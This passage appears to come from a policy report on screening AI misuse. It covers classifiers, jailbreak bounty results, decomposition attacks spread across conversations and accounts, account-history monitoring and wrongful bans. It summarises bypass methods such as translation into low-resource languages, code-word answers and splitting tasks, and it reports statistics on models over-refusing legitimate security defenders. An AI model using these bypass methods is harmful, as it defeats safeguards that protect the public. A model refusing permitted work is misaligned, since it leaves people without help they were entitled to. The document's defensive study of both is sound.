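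Journalists face a different difficulty because their honest purpose may be to test whether a safeguard works. The *Guardian* reporter used a false company name and the MIT researchers used a pseudonym. Similar false answers would be a material breach of OpenAI's biology terms, so a rule against lying also forbids tests that could show how easily liars get through. Government red-teaming provides some of this testing for DNA. A developer could allow such tests if reporters registered them in advance with a department that doesn't handle applications.

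The burden also falls on institutions. 王 reports that Esvelt expects the new DNA policy to create a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers. If AI companies ask the same officers to confirm what each scientist wants a model for, small universities will probably struggle first.

Several changes would reduce the burden on applicants without returning to statements of purpose that no evidence supports. Developers can ask for evidence only when a request is dangerous, as DNA suppliers do. They can also accept references from people who know the applicant's work. In 2010, US officials gave this option to DNA customers who had no affiliation or publications. Edison and colleagues propose that researchers register a controlled sequence once, by either describing their goal or uploading an existing biosafety approval, so that any supplier could then check the registration automatically. Monrad,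 Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers in their goals for 2030, alongside wider screening.

A right of appeal would also help those who can't supply the usual documents. In 2010 US officials decided against recommending one for customers whose DNA orders were refused, because suppliers already reserved the right to turn down orders for many reasons. The lack of an appeal was easier to defend for DNA, which dozens of companies sell, than it is for a model that only one company offers.

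## Screening single requests for misuse

A company that hosts a model can also run misuse classifiers on each request as it arrives, regardless of who sent it or what purpose they declared. But a classifier has little information beyond the words of the conversation, and in computer security honest users and criminals often use the same words.

### How a request gets screened

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a two-stage check for cyber misuse. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a simple formula that scores how harmful a conversation looks, using numbers a model already computes while processing it, so it adds almost no computation. If the score is high, a second language model, trained to recognize misuse, assesses the conversation. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block it.

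A request to fix a spreadsheet formula will normally pass the probe and be answered directly. A question about how a piece of ransomware spreads will probably go to the second model, which has to judge whether the user is studying the ransomware or building it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system, built to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe can be oversensitive because most of its false alarms only add some computation. But harmful requests the probe misses never reach the second model. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the second model catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about 93%.

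OpenAI's biology safeguards start with a classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers for cyber misuse that, like Anthropic's probe, use the model's internal computations.

The provider also has to decide how to handle a flagged request. It can refuse, or it can pass the request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does on most interfaces. At launch, that weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. The provider can also let the answer through and have staff review the conversation later, since people are too slow to check requests while customers wait.

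Falling back to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive for an honest user, so the developer can flag more requests. But a malicious user still gets whatever help the weaker model will give. Fable 5 was therefore about as capable as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, and the average harmful score is three standard deviations above the average harmless one.

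| Threshold | Harmful requests missed, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2 | 158,700 |
| Middle | 16 | 22,800 |
| High | 50 | 1,350 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 48 more harmful requests but refuses about 157,000 more harmless ones. Because misuse is rare here, false flags outnumber correct ones by 27 to 1 even at the high threshold. Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the two averages were four standard deviations apart, the high threshold would miss 16 harmful requests instead of 50 and still refuse 1,350 harmless ones.

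Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious, because a user who gets only slightly past the blocking threshold will mostly reach harmless answers.

### The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025

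*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic's current classifiers descend from. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of content categories to allow or block. For example, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibited help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, disguised them with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its score as the model writes, so the system can stop an answer before it is finished.

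Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all such questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No submission answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

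The researchers then retuned the system, this time to block help with chemical weapons, and tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques not in its training data. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation.

These impressive results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused almost half of its traffic, while the usable version faced only automated attacks. The 0.38% figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

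### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through innocent-looking text for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in code words that looked harmless when read without the prompt. These disguises also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a science exam fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another.

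The researchers fixed the second weakness by having one classifier read each answer together with its prompt. This cost more, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. They compared the four versions:

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
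| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The version with the probe adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, meaning a technique that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

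The savings are clear, but the evidence that this version is harder to break is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, so a version no harder to break would still have shown one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The version with two classifiers also went through the bounty without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

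Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, a drop of 87%. Most of that drop probably came from better tuning, because Anthropic's updated version of the older design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained the same kind of system on examples of cyber misuse, especially long tasks in which the model works as an agent. In one test, the model tried to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. This took 27 turns on average, so an attacker might have kept some useful work from before the block.

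The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers to single prompts about cyberattacks. SC Media describes a bounty in which participants spent about 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts. They found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal one. Anthropic also ran automated attacks that could go back and try again after each block. These succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

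After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published four categories of cyber use and explained how its classifiers should treat each one.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
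| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart | Allow |

Anthropic meant Fable 5 to refuse all penetration testing, even though it is a legal profession. Anthropic counts a refusal as a false positive only when the classifier wasn't intended to block that use, so refusing a penetration tester's request doesn't count. The resulting false positive rate understates how much legitimate work the classifiers block.

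### The new classifier of July 2026

Anthropic added a classifier before Fable 5's return to block the technique Amazon's researchers had reported, and says it does so in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything the technique unlocked, the classifier prevented little harm, and its main benefit was helping to end the June order.

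A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5, but saw far more wrongful blocks in testing. Fable 5 often passed requests about catalogued vulnerabilities and their likely impact, which are basic to defensive work, to Opus 4.8. Even 5% is 100 times the share of traffic that the weapons classifiers flagged in December 2025, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

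Anthropic has since narrowed the block. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, the model will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that people can read, but not in compiled programs. Having the source is a reasonable clue to who is asking, because a program's owner usually has it and attackers often have only the compiled version. But the clue is not very reliable, since anyone can download the source code of an open-source program, and a hospital may have good reason to check a compiled program it bought.

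In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught all the harmful examples and blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's. They still blocked more defensive coding than the classifiers for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes the time needed to jailbreak some models rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, AISI's testers got past the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according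 to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

These testers are among the best in the world, so most amateurs would take much longer or give up. But a criminal group that can hire people with similar skills could easily afford a day of their work. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks also holds in longer sessions.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to screen than biology

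Anthropic acknowledges that a penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier can't determine either from the request. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because it would still give two identical requests the same score. Anthropic says it will keep blocking this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors.

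Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Anthropic notes that defenders regularly practice evading security software and copying data out of a network to check whether their own alarms would go off. It prohibits both anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of harm.

Biology has a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Worried about this overlap between beneficial and dangerous research, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, including questions about symptoms and lab results.

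In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. The new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests, so most of the requests that the old one rerouted were probably harmless.

The classifier could improve this much because the content of a biology question often does distinguish one kind of user from another. A patient who wants to understand a blood test doesn't need to know how to grow a virus. Far fewer people work with dangerous pathogens than maintain and test software, so blocking the most dangerous topics affects fewer honest users. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the August update, so professional researchers could not use Fable 5 for much of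 their work. They have to apply for trusted access, as penetration testers do.

### How often models refuse legitimate defenders

The best measurement of how often AI models refuse legitimate security requests comes from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts that the students had written, all of them legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or watered-down answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

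The models refused most often on the tasks where the students most needed help. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But those words alone predicted refusals poorly. A measure of each prompt's overall meaning predicted them much better, so refusals probably depended on how closely a request resembled an attack.

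The models refused students more often when they said they had permission, rejecting 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the mention of authorization, the models refused only 13.7% of the same tasks. The models refused half of the prompts that combined a mention of authorization with attack vocabulary, though the published rates imply there were only about ten. Some suspicion is justified, since the hackers who posed as security testers in 2025 made similar statements, but claiming permission, which anyone can do, shouldn't leave an honest user worse off than saying nothing.

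These rates may not apply to current systems, because all three models date from 2024 and Campbell and colleagues measured the models' own refusals, not those of separate classifiers. However, each refusal may now do more harm. A student can rephrase a question or do the work by hand, but an automated agent defending a network may fail and leave a machine exposed.

### Unequal errors by language and dialect

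Classifiers for offensive speech provide the best evidence of unequal treatment. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites earlier research in which such classifiers labelled African American English offensive up to twice as often as other English. The paper also tests whether five open systems can tell harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but still performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

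In tests, language models and safety classifiers also behave differently across languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. The lack of refusals helps Swahili speakers with harmless questions, but it may also mean that the model recognizes less harm in Swahili. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that safety classifiers trained on both English and African languages still performed better in English.

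The evidence on whether a user's dialect affects a model's answers is mixed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that a stated racial identity affected the answers of Google's open-weight model Gemma-3 far more than dialect did. The model gave evasive answers to 28.6% of prompts from users who said they were Black and 20.0% of prompts from users who said they were white. When the prompts used African American English without stating an identity, the rate was 5.3%, close to the 4.3% for the white comparison group.

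If a classifier's scores run higher in one language than in another, a single threshold can be too strict in the first and too lax in the second. Honest users mostly write in the language they know, but an attacker can translate a prompt into whichever language works best. In a 2023 experiment that Sabadin and colleagues describe, translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training data raised the success rate against one widely used model from under 1% to 79%. No comparable test of cyber or biology classifiers seems to exist. Anthropic includes translations in its training data, which should help, but it would have to measure errors in each language to know how much.

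A developer therefore has to count both missed misuse and wrongful refusals in each language. Sabadin and colleagues warn that if a developer publishes only the wrongful refusals, the language its system interprets least accurately can appear to be treated most fairly.

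## Watching accounts over time

Misuse classifiers mostly judge each conversation by itself. A provider can also examine what an account has done over weeks or months and compare it with other accounts. This can reveal misuse that no single request would show, but the provider has to keep and search the records of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

### How harmless requests add up

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraud in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked the models for cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants do. No single cover letter shows that the applicant's identity is false, so the provider had to compare many conversations to recognize the fraud.

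Users can also get around refusals by splitting up a task. The 2025 benchmark includes 50 multiple-choice biology questions that are too hard for weak models and that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, asked GPT-5 each part and combined the answers, 50.6% of the final answers were correct.

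Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found a smaller effect in nine models, most of them newer. They tried to get help with a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when they asked for everything at once, 26% when they spread the task over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used a new conversation for each part. Dividing the task made little difference with at least two of the models. An attempt counted as a success if it produced half the components on a checklist, so these rates overstate how often an attacker would get something that works.

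### From a risk score to a ban

Rereading an account's whole history after every message would take too much computation, so a provider can have software reduce each exchange to a short summary or a risk score. Scoring can take very little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that used one extra processor, slowed a model's output by only 0.6%, and caught more misuse than a second language model reading the text.

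The provider then combines the scores. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and one kind of request is ten times as common among malicious users as among honest ones. One such request raises the chance that an account is malicious to about one in 10,000. If five such requests were independent evidence, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 100,000, and the chance would be about one in two.

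In practice, requests from the same account are rarely independent. A penetration tester who sends one request that looks like an attack will probably send hundreds, all for the same innocent reason. Five of these requests may give the provider little more evidence than one, and a system that multiplies their likelihood ratios as if they were independent will calculate a probability close to 1 that an honest tester is a criminal.

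A simple average of the scores has a different weakness, because harmless requests dilute it. The provider can avoid this by keeping only the most suspicious requests, but that puts heavy users at a disadvantage. If 0.5% of an honest person's requests look suspicious by chance, the provider will have kept about two requests from someone who has sent 400 and about 50 from someone who has sent 10,000.

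A provider can also group accounts that seem to belong to the same person or organization. Useful clues include shared payment cards, devices and network addresses, and near-identical prompts. Each can mislead. For example, students in one dormitory may share a network address, and colleagues may share a company card.

A human investigator can read the conversations from accounts that still look suspicious and search for evidence elsewhere, such as social media posts that match a model's answers. The provider then chooses a response. A warning gives an honest user the chance to explain, but it also prompts an attacker to be more careful. Restricting only the dangerous capability harms an honest user less than a ban would, so it suits uncertain cases better. A ban makes sense when the evidence is strong or when waiting for more could allow serious harm.

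### How well history-based detectors work

The 2025 benchmark compares a detector that reads single prompts with one that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and judges them together. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. With the language model Llama-3-70B as the judge, keeping a history raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model trained on the same kind of attack improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The simulated users sent between 10 and 400 prompts, and false positives rose considerably for every detector when attackers mixed in many harmless prompts.

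Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, ignores what users say they want and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components of each attack, such as a working copy of a login page. A language model reads the answers from each conversation and ticks off any components they contain. The ticks stay on the user's record, and the system flags the user once the record covers a set share of any one attack. Isak and Dressman compared three approaches on 336 simulated histories:

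| What the detector judges | Attacks caught | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all conversations | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The list of components obtained (Magnet) | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the gain came from looking across conversations, since the two detectors that did so performed almost equally well. Magnet held up better when an attacker flooded the history with copies of old messages, because it counts each component only once. But it can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. It also can't distinguish a criminal from someone who runs phishing-awareness training, because both users' histories contain the same components.

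The high precision comes from a test set in which attacks were common. If half of the histories were attacks, the figures imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. If one user in 10,000 were malicious, then at the same error rates only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

Both of these detectors assume that an attacker uses one account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack spread over many. A weak open-weight model planned a hacking task and gave small pieces of it to separate copies of GPT-5.2. An ordinary monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds.

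Their own monitor scores each request and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious members together. The test mixed attacks into harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing tasks:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
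| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor is better and adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also helped against jailbreaks, because people who develop them tend to try variants from several accounts. But at the lowest error rate in the table, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 14,700 of them. The monitor's advantage also shrank as the share of harmless conversations grew, and real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

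A flag is also more useful if it comes at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work and marked where each harmful one turned harmful. When allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the attacks that users had split into innocent-looking steps. But their first flag came between the first harmful action and the completion of the attack in only 14% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no harm itself.

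Most monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. Interrupting such a conversation achieves little, but the refused request can still be useful evidence about the account, provided the refusal wasn't a mistake.

### Studying use without reading conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in December 2024, finds patterns of use without requiring staff to read conversations. Claude summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system then drops groups with too few users, and a final automated check looks for any remaining private details. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with tax forms without learning who they are.

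Clio can reveal coordinated misuse. Anthropic reported using it to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged harmless questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides lone attackers. If a group appears only when it has at least 50 users, one person planning a biological attack won't show up. A summary may also leave out the detail that made a conversation dangerous. Before Anthropic can ban anyone, authorized staff have to trace a group back to its accounts, and those users then lose the privacy that aggregation gave them.

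This kind of analysis also comes too late to stop an attack in progress. Brown and colleagues considered regrouping all past conversations for each new request too slow and expensive for live traffic, so their monitor compares each request with summaries of existing groups. Clio is better suited to discovering a new kind of misuse, which the provider can then train a faster detector to recognize.

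### What providers have caught

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, announced bans on accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians had set up a fake research center in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to produce forged leaks, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. The center's local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

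The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation ran for about 15 months, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. Antoniuk doesn't report how OpenAI found either group, or when the Russian group began.

Both groups reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian accounts had already got past its location rule when the company identified them.

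OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity prices. The other criticized US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI explains why it linked the accounts to China, but not what first drew its attention to them or how long they had been active.

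Most of these requests contained little for a classifier to block. Many Americans worry about their electricity bills, and some of the posts linked to genuine news stories. The evidence of deception came from the accounts' other activity, which included work reports on how to avoid detection by social media platforms. OpenAI has an interest in this case, because data centers are essential to its business and one group was connected to accounts spreading false claims about the company.

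OpenAI reported other bans during the year:

- In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a scam network that posed as a dating agency to deceive young men in Indonesia, and a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar.
- In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts promoting a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

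Another case from February shows that an account's history can reveal more than a single refused request. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI concluded from these that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

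Anthropic pieced together evidence from separate sessions to identify the 2025 campaign by hackers who posed as security testers, according to Brown and colleagues. This is the clearest account of how a provider found an operation.

These reports show that monitoring can find organized groups that location rules and single-request checks missed, but not what share it finds, because nobody knows how many operations escaped. The published cases were also probably easier to detect than average. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write updates to their superiors about their own work, which a more careful group would not describe to an American company.

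A provider could estimate how many campaigns it misses by asking testers to run realistic ones on the live service without warning its investigators. If the investigators found 12 of 40 test campaigns, the provider would be detecting roughly 30% of campaigns of that kind. The result would not apply to attackers who behave differently from the testers, but the provider would learn more from it than from another list of campaigns it had caught.

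### What an account's history leaves out

A banned user who opens a new account starts with a clean record unless the provider recognizes them. The provider could give new accounts less access for the first few weeks, but this would also delay honest newcomers, and an attacker could wait or buy an older account.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor relying on the requests alone can stop attackers while keeping wrongful refusals rare, if the attackers can use accounts the provider can't link and can try again after a refusal. Better classifiers do not remove this limit, so the provider needs other information, such as verified identities, or has to make new accounts expensive.

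Attackers also use several providers, so each company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. One Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Stop News, came back after the company exposed it in October 2024. OpenAI had banned it again by October 2025, and its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the group had also tried to make videos with other companies' tools.

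An attacker who uses an open-weight model can keep the most incriminating part of an attack, its goal, out of every provider's records. In the attack that Brown and colleagues simulated in 2026, the model that was given the goal could have run on the attacker's own computer. That model solved none of the hacking tasks by itself, but it solved between 36.7% and 40% of them when GPT-5.2 did the separate pieces of the work. Providers could see more of an operation by comparing records, but they would have to share information about customers, most of whom would be innocent.

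Zero data retention removes the history. A provider can still run a classifier while the model is answering, but it can't store a customer's 30 most suspicious prompts, and investigators would have no conversations to read afterwards. Magnet's list of ticks would take up little space and contain none of the customer's words. A contract could let the provider keep such a list, though a bank or law firm might object even to that, because the ticks reveal something about its work.

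Hospitals, banks and security companies have good reasons to want zero data retention. They handle confidential information, and a provider's archive of their prompts would be valuable to a thief. But if an employee uses the model to commit a crime, the employer's own logs may be the only record. A provider could therefore require these customers to keep logs and search them when the provider reports a concern.

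A user's history is also harder to track when they reach models through another company's platform. Isak and Dressman used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through GitHub Copilot. If such a platform sends requests from thousands of users through a single account, treating them as one user would make the account look like it belonged to a criminal gathering the components of many attacks. To tell users apart, AI developers would need the platform to pass on a stable code for each one, which need not include a name. The platform could also monitor its users itself, but it would see only what they did there.

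Even successful detection may come too late. Brown and colleagues found that an ordinary monitor typically caught older attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, but an attack spread over many accounts could nearly complete the break-in before it was caught. Their monitor caught such attacks about 30% earlier (by one measure, after 25 harmful steps instead of 37). Banning an account can't recover stolen data or retract the articles that the Iranian operation had placed over 15 months.

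Some people need so little help from an AI model to cause harm that their accounts never build up a history to monitor. Before an attacker set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The question about targets seems alarming now, but novelists and worried residents ask similar things, and a monitor has little time to distinguish them from an attacker who asks only a few questions.

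### Privacy, research and wrongful bans

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. A company that keeps these conversations to look for misuse also creates a record that thieves may steal, staff may abuse and courts may demand. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and warn that their results do not show that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

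A provider can make monitoring less intrusive by deleting unsuspicious conversations quickly, keeping scores longer than text, and logging each time an employee opens a conversation. However, an investigator may later need a deleted conversation that seemed harmless at the time. Slow attacks are the hardest to detect when a provider keeps conversations only briefly.

Monitoring can also discourage legitimate work. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading about terrorism was legal, and most of these readers presumably had innocent reasons. A company's misuse monitor is less threatening than a spy agency, but a virologist who depends on one AI model may still avoid asking a legitimate question if she could lose her account for it.

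Monitoring accounts over time poses the greatest risk to researchers whose work resembles misuse over long periods. A journalist who investigates influence operations may ask a model to translate hundreds of propaganda posts, and a security teacher may build a new phishing example every term. A longer history makes both look more suspicious unless the provider also records their reasons and takes them into account.

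A wrongful ban does more damage than a wrongful refusal. The user may lose saved work and a tool their job depends on, and a ban on a company's account can affect every employee. Banning linked accounts is even riskier, because one mistaken link can shut out a person who never sent a suspicious request.

Appeals correct some of these errors, but successful appeals are a poor measure of how many bans were wrong. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 400 of them by mistake. If 100 of the 400 honest users appeal and 80 succeed, the provider has reversed 8% of its bans, although 40% were wrong. The other 320 remain banned. Most of them never appealed, perhaps because they didn't know how or had already moved to a competitor. To measure wrongful bans, a provider would need independent reviewers to check a random sample of all its bans, including those that nobody appealed.

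A flagged user also needs to know the reason for the flag in order to contest it. With a detector like Magnet, a provider can say which components led to the flag, and the teacher can explain why she needed a copy of a login page. A user flagged only because their requests resembled those of a suspicious group has much less to respond to. Sun and colleagues found that attackers could learn what a monitor allows by seeing which requests it blocked, even without being given reasons. Detailed reasons would help attackers further, but a provider could limit this by giving them only to users who verify their identity, so that an attacker would need a new identity for each attempt to learn from an appeal.

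## Combining the criteria

AI companies rarely rely on a single criterion. A penetration-testing firm that wants OpenAI's strongest cyber models has to be in an eligible region, prove that it exists, describe its work and accept monitoring afterwards. Each check stops some malicious users the others would miss, but also turns away some honest ones. Someone therefore has to decide how many checks to apply to each capability and how strict to make them.

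### Two proposals for graded access

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) offers developers three approaches to releasing models with cyber capabilities. The developer first rates the model's skill in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state hacking team). The highest of these becomes the overall rating, so a model at level 2 in most areas and level 5 at finding vulnerabilities is a level 5 model.

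The Promote Access approach suits models of modest ability. The developer opens the model to everyone, perhaps by publishing its weights, and may pay important defenders to adopt it. Under the Manage Access approach, the developer gives operating-system makers and large security companies a version with few safeguards. Smaller firms and researchers get a version that will write a demonstration exploit but won't plan a campaign against a named target, and everyone else gets the ordinary version.

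Deny by Default is for models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, and it gives access to only a few defenders. In its strictest form, only the owner runs the model, and it offers simulated attacks as a service. A bank, for example, would learn its own weaknesses without sending the model a prompt.

The model's capability determines which approach applies, and a defender's maturity and criticality determine its priority for access. Maturity is how well an organization can protect and use the tool, and criticality is how much others depend on the organization. A regional water company may have high criticality but low maturity, so it badly needs the tool but might have it stolen. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes giving such organizations priority along with extra support. It also favors suppliers that can pass the benefit on to many customers, as Anthropic does with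 its code scanner.

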